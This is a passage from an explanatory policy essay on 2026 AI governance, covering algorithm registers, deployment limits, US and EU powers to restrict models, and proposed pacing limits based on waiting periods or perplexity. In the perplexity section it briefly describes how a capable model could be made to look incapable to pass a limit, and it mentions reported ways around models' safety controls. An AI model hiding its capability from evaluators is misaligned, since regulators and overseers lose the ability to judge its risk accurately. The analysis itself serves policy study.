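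The first result suggests that notifying regulators could help, because the police knew whom to watch and had the power to act. The second result doesn't carry over to AI in the same way, because a model has no job or neighbours to lose, so a public label will not make it behave worse. The company that sells the model can lose customers, but it can respond by either fixing the product or renaming it.

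Publicly labeling an AI model as dangerous may attract people who want to misuse it. A public list of models that can find unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems shows criminals which models to use. The risk is greatest for downloadable models, since nobody can cut off a suspicious user. It is smaller where published test scores already suggest which models are capable, and it hardly arises for hiring software, because a criminal gains nothing from learning that a tool ranks applicants.

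### Medical-device classes

American regulators put medical devices into three classes. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Most class II devices get clearance because they resemble a product already on the market. Class III devices, such as heart valves, usually need full approval based on clinical evidence.

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Its figures give a rather different impression when compared with the US Government Accountability Office's (2009) count of how devices reached the market.

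| Route to market | Share of listed devices, 2003–2007 | Share of most serious recalls, 2005–2009 | Recall share divided by device share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, mostly class I | 67% | 7% | 0.1 |
| Clearance by similarity, mostly class II | 31% | 71% | 2.3 |
| Full approval, mostly class III | 1% | 19% | 19 |

Zuckerman and colleagues stressed that most of these recalls involved devices that had never gone through full approval, which is a fair criticism of the lighter review. But the middle group has about 30 times as many devices as the top one. Per device, the top group had roughly eight times as many serious recalls as the middle group and far more than the bottom one. The device classes therefore seem to rank risk in the right order, unlike the federal offender tiers.

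The ratios are rough because the periods differ and the 1% is rounded. The comparison is also partly circular, because regulators reserve class III for devices whose failure could kill someone and use the same criterion to identify the most serious recalls. Finally, the list shows how many kinds of device there are, not how many patients have each kind, which can vary widely.

Medical device classification is the best of the older schemes for sorting AI by use, since a device's class depends on what it is for and what happens if it fails. It offers much less support for labeling a general-purpose model. A heart valve has the same use in every hospital, and its manufacturer can usually find out which hospitals bought a faulty batch, but a downloadable model has no fixed use and its developer does not know who has copies.

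### Readers who can act

The strongest case for publishing information about AI holds even if ordinary people don't read it. When the British government consulted the public about its register, people said they might not read the records themselves but wanted specialists to be able to examine them on their behalf, according to Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*.

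Suppose each of the 300 applicants in the earlier example has a 1% chance of reading a notice closely enough to spot a fault. If their chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will spot it. One is enough if that person can alert a trade union, a journalist or an authority that will investigate on behalf of the other 299, but not if the hotline sends the call to the wrong office.

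Specialists have used published records to scrutinize AI systems. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems because employers had posted their audits. Because the American government publishes its inventory every year, researchers noticed that agencies had downgraded 32 uses. Pi and colleagues cite work in which civil society groups used British records to investigate government algorithms. Registers also save these groups some effort. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) points out that a register makes the institution take the initiative in disclosing information, while under freedom of information laws somebody first has to know what to ask for.

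The press can also put pressure on the people who run a register. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that Britain's register contained little. Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?* quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitting to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent". Only two records had appeared that year before the article, and about 50 followed in the next six months. Kyle's department said at the time that more records were already on the way, so the article may have caused only part of the increase.

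These examples show better scrutiny but don't establish that it reduced harm. The British government isn't measuring whether its records reduce harm either. In March 2026 it evaluated how well they increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Trust is an odd measure of success, because a register that exposed a dangerous system ought to reduce trust in that system.

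Some inexpensive changes would make registers more useful to specialists. Gerchick and colleagues propose a central public collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format and a rule against overwriting old versions. Das and Guha recommend that registers show whether a blank means nobody asked the question or nobody answered it. I think employers should also have to state publicly that they use a hiring tool and why they consider it exempt, which would remove much of the uncertainty behind null compliance.

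It will be difficult to measure whether the EU's notices reduce harm. Prescott and Rockoff could separate the effects of two policies because US states introduced them at different times, but the EU's notices for people affected by high-risk systems start in every member state on 2 December 2027. Researchers who want a baseline for wrongful rejections in hiring or lending need to collect it before then.

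## Whether the top tier should restrict deployment

Most top-tier duties leave a company free to release its model once it has completed the required testing, reporting and publication. Deployment limits take away some of that freedom, and there are four main kinds.

- A delay keeps a model off the market for a set time, or until somebody has finished testing it.
- A vetted release gives the model only to approved users at first, such as companies that maintain widely used software.
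- A ban on particular uses leaves the model on sale but forbids, for example, social scoring.
- A withdrawal stops the provider from supplying a model that is already out. A recall in EU law goes further and cuts off customers who already have it.

Banning harmful uses of a model is the least disruptive option because harmless uses can continue, but it depends on users obeying the ban, and someone planning a cyberattack won't. Withdrawing the model works even against people who ignore rules, but everyone else loses access too.

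### When a delay is worth its cost

The case for restricting deployment is that some harms can't be undone. An employer can reconsider a wrongly rejected applicant, but notifying a regulator doesn't help people who have already died in an engineered epidemic.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model would bring its users benefits worth 10 million a day, and that the worst disaster it could cause would cost one trillion. Delaying its release by 30 days would cost 300 million in lost benefits, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than 3 in 10,000.

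That threshold is low if the developer's own tests cannot rule out serious help with weapons. But a delay lowers the risk only if someone uses the time to find and fix a flaw. Thirty days in the queue at an understaffed agency would also cost 300 million and prevent nothing. Some of the lost benefits are safety benefits, because during a delay a hospital's security staff can't use the model to find weaknesses that attackers may already know about.

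Competitors also limit the benefit of a delay, because downloadable models have recently matched the cyber capabilities of closed ones after about six months. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits could slow domestic innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

### The American review of new models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary review of the most advanced models. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

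The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the order requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

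PBS puts the 30 days before public release, but Taft's summary puts them before release to the trusted partners. If Taft is right, ordinary customers would wait 30 days plus however long the partners have the model to themselves.

Some officials had compared the planned review to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Section 3(c) of the order rules this out by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section nonetheless creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which is what a mandatory system would need most.

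### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick separately imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a letter to the company. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. It was a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which only a small group of users could get, according to The Independent's *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world.

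The controls formally applied only to certain users, but Anthropic had no way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

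The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported ways to get past the models' safety controls. If so, it was odd to restrict access by nationality. This left American criminals able to use the same methods and cut off a hospital in Britain that had done nothing wrong.

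Commerce authorised release to specific trusted partners later in June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable was available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to additional safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Without that information, another developer cannot tell which safeguards would keep its own model from being restricted.

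OpenAI faced a milder restriction in the same weeks. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. RANE reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default, but thought cooperating was the best way to get wider access approved.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

The title of Adam Conner's October article for the legal publication Lawfare refers to a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, stresses that the Trump administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that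 officials finalised the framework in early August, and calls it voluntary "in name only".

The description fits because, although a developer in July 2026 could legally decline the review, it had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's product by letter and had no published rule on how to avoid the same treatment. Most companies would probably submit the model and wait, much as they would under a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and counted both the Fable withdrawal and the GPT-5.6 release as confirmation.

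The disclaimer in Section 3(c) still matters in court. An article in Just Security argues that a mandatory permit would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law. Lutnick's letter relied on export control law instead. Those rules have long treated giving sensitive technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of a model.

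A proper licensing system would protect developers better in some respects, because it would normally have published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The June letter was sent without even a review by other agencies, an undersecretary at Commerce told Congress, adding that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports a government power to block unsafe deployments but calls this version arbitrary. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

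The James Madison Institute, a think tank, objects to any advance approval. If a company's revenue depends on an official's consent, the official can ask for things that have nothing to do with safety, such as changes to a model's answers about politics. Published criteria would reduce this danger, though a classified benchmark makes it hard for outsiders to check whether officials applied them fairly.

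### The EU's slower powers

The European Commission can also take a model off the market, but the process has more steps. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand the access this requires. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

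Before making such a request, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. So safeguards may prevent a recall, even though they cannot take a model out of the upper tier.

The Commission has made little use of these powers. It had sent formal questions to providers and was considering investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but had not announced a restriction or recall of any general-purpose model by early December. Its access to Mythos came from an agreement with Anthropic that the Commission confirmed on 1 June, two months before it could have demanded access, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Conner's question about sharing with foreign governments could become practical if the American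 framework forbids a developer to show a new model to foreign officials, because the developer could then face a European demand that it is not allowed to meet.

Lutnick's letter took a model offline within a day. Nobody knows how long the European procedure would take, and a dialogue of several weeks would be much too slow for a model that people were already using to attack hospitals. But the provider would at least learn from the procedure what it had to fix.

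### A waiting period for AI research

Governments and companies also disagree about where a limit should begin. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the law to slow the use of AI to build better AI. The worry is that each model speeds up work on the next until people can no longer follow what is happening. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to develop its successor. He rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. His plan also includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

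*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days and has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The voluntary period is presumably shorter because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors.

The length of the wait determines how long a laboratory can use its newest model to help build the next one. Suppose a laboratory finishes a much stronger model every 120 days. A 14-day wait leaves 106 days for the newest model to work on its successor, while a 90-day wait leaves only 30. If faster research cut the cycle to 60 days, a 14-day wait would still leave 46 days, but a 90-day wait would prevent any model from helping to build its immediate successor.

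The proposal would not have to stop customers from using the model for medicine or accounting in the meantime. But the law would have to deal with customers who are AI developers. Otherwise, a rival could rent the model and start using it for research on the first day.

Amodei argues in the same essay that the size of AI's risks depends on its developers' choices and safeguards. A fixed waiting period fits this view badly because it is the same length for careful and careless laboratories. That uniformity also makes the rule easy to enforce, since an inspector only has to check dates and computer logs.

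### A limit measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure of capability, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

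Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model sees part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Testers then take text the model has not seen and look at the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4. This means that, on average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid perplexities below a certain number.

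OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in predicting text is the progress worth tracking. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in return but disagreed about the limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code, and none of this affects the pretraining loss. Anthropic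 also objected, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

There is good evidence that pretraining loss misses large differences in capability. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph also shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's pretraining score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. It would have been more effective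 recently, because pretraining scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3.

Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare, partly because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 2 and a perplexity of about 7.4, while one that splits it into 800 tokens has a loss per token of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem.

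Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would appear incapable and pass any limit. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues share the worry that a company could save up better training methods while a perplexity limit lasts, which they call an "overhang". When the limit ends, or when someone steals the methods, several months of progress could arrive at once. They would still welcome the limit, because it gains time and other rules could cover what it misses, but they would prefer one that also slowed the search for better methods.

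Altman and Brockman leave out most of what a regulator would need. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the agreement. They do suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is arguably a better test than perplexity because it concerns the danger directly, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

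### Do the limits protect the leaders?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December 2026 Axios report. Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

The charge that regulation favors large companies is plausible for rules with a large fixed cost. If audits and evaluators cost $30 million a year, that is 0.15% of revenue for a laboratory that earns $20 billion and 15% for one that earns $200 million. Exempting small companies only partly helps, because a challenger would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

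The charge fits the proposed speed limits less well. A perplexity limit stops the leading laboratory first and lets the others catch up, and whoever has the best model loses most from a ban on using the newest model for research. Leaders could still benefit if the limit stayed in place after everyone had reached it, since competition would then depend more on money, customers and reinforcement learning. OpenAI gives a different reason for wanting shared rules, saying that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A rule for everyone would spare cautious companies that disadvantage. A company could want such a rule for either reason, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is good.

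### Which limits can be lifted?

A model's risk depends partly on where it is used, who uses it and what safeguards are in place, so a deployment limit that ignores all of these will sometimes restrict harmless uses. The limits of 2026 differ considerably in how much they account for these factors.

| Limit | Does it depend on the setting? | Does it depend on the user? | Can safeguards lift it? |
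|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | No | Yes, trusted partners get the model first | Unknown while the framework is secret |
| Commerce letter of 12 June | No | On paper, but everyone lost access | Apparently |
| EU restriction or recall | It could, if the Commission wrote it that way | It could | Yes, through binding commitments |
| Amodei's waiting period | Yes, it covers only AI development | Developers only | No, it ends after a fixed time |
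| Perplexity limit | No | No | Yes, once safeguards meet an agreed standard |

There is good reason to apply limits on help with weapons or hacking in every setting, because attackers can choose which setting they use. It is still sensible to lift the limits for known users. A software company that repairs flaws gains a lot from early access, and the provider can monitor and close its account. This requires the provider to know who its users are, and the June letter failed on this point.

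For open-weight models, the last two columns of the table would be "no" for almost any limit. Nobody controls the copies once the weights are published, so the decision whether to restrict deployment has to come before then. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

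American courts may not allow a strict rule. If a model's weights count as speech, requiring a licence to publish them could violate the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open models. The government may therefore find it harder to restrict open models, which nobody can recall, than hosted models, which a provider can still switch off.
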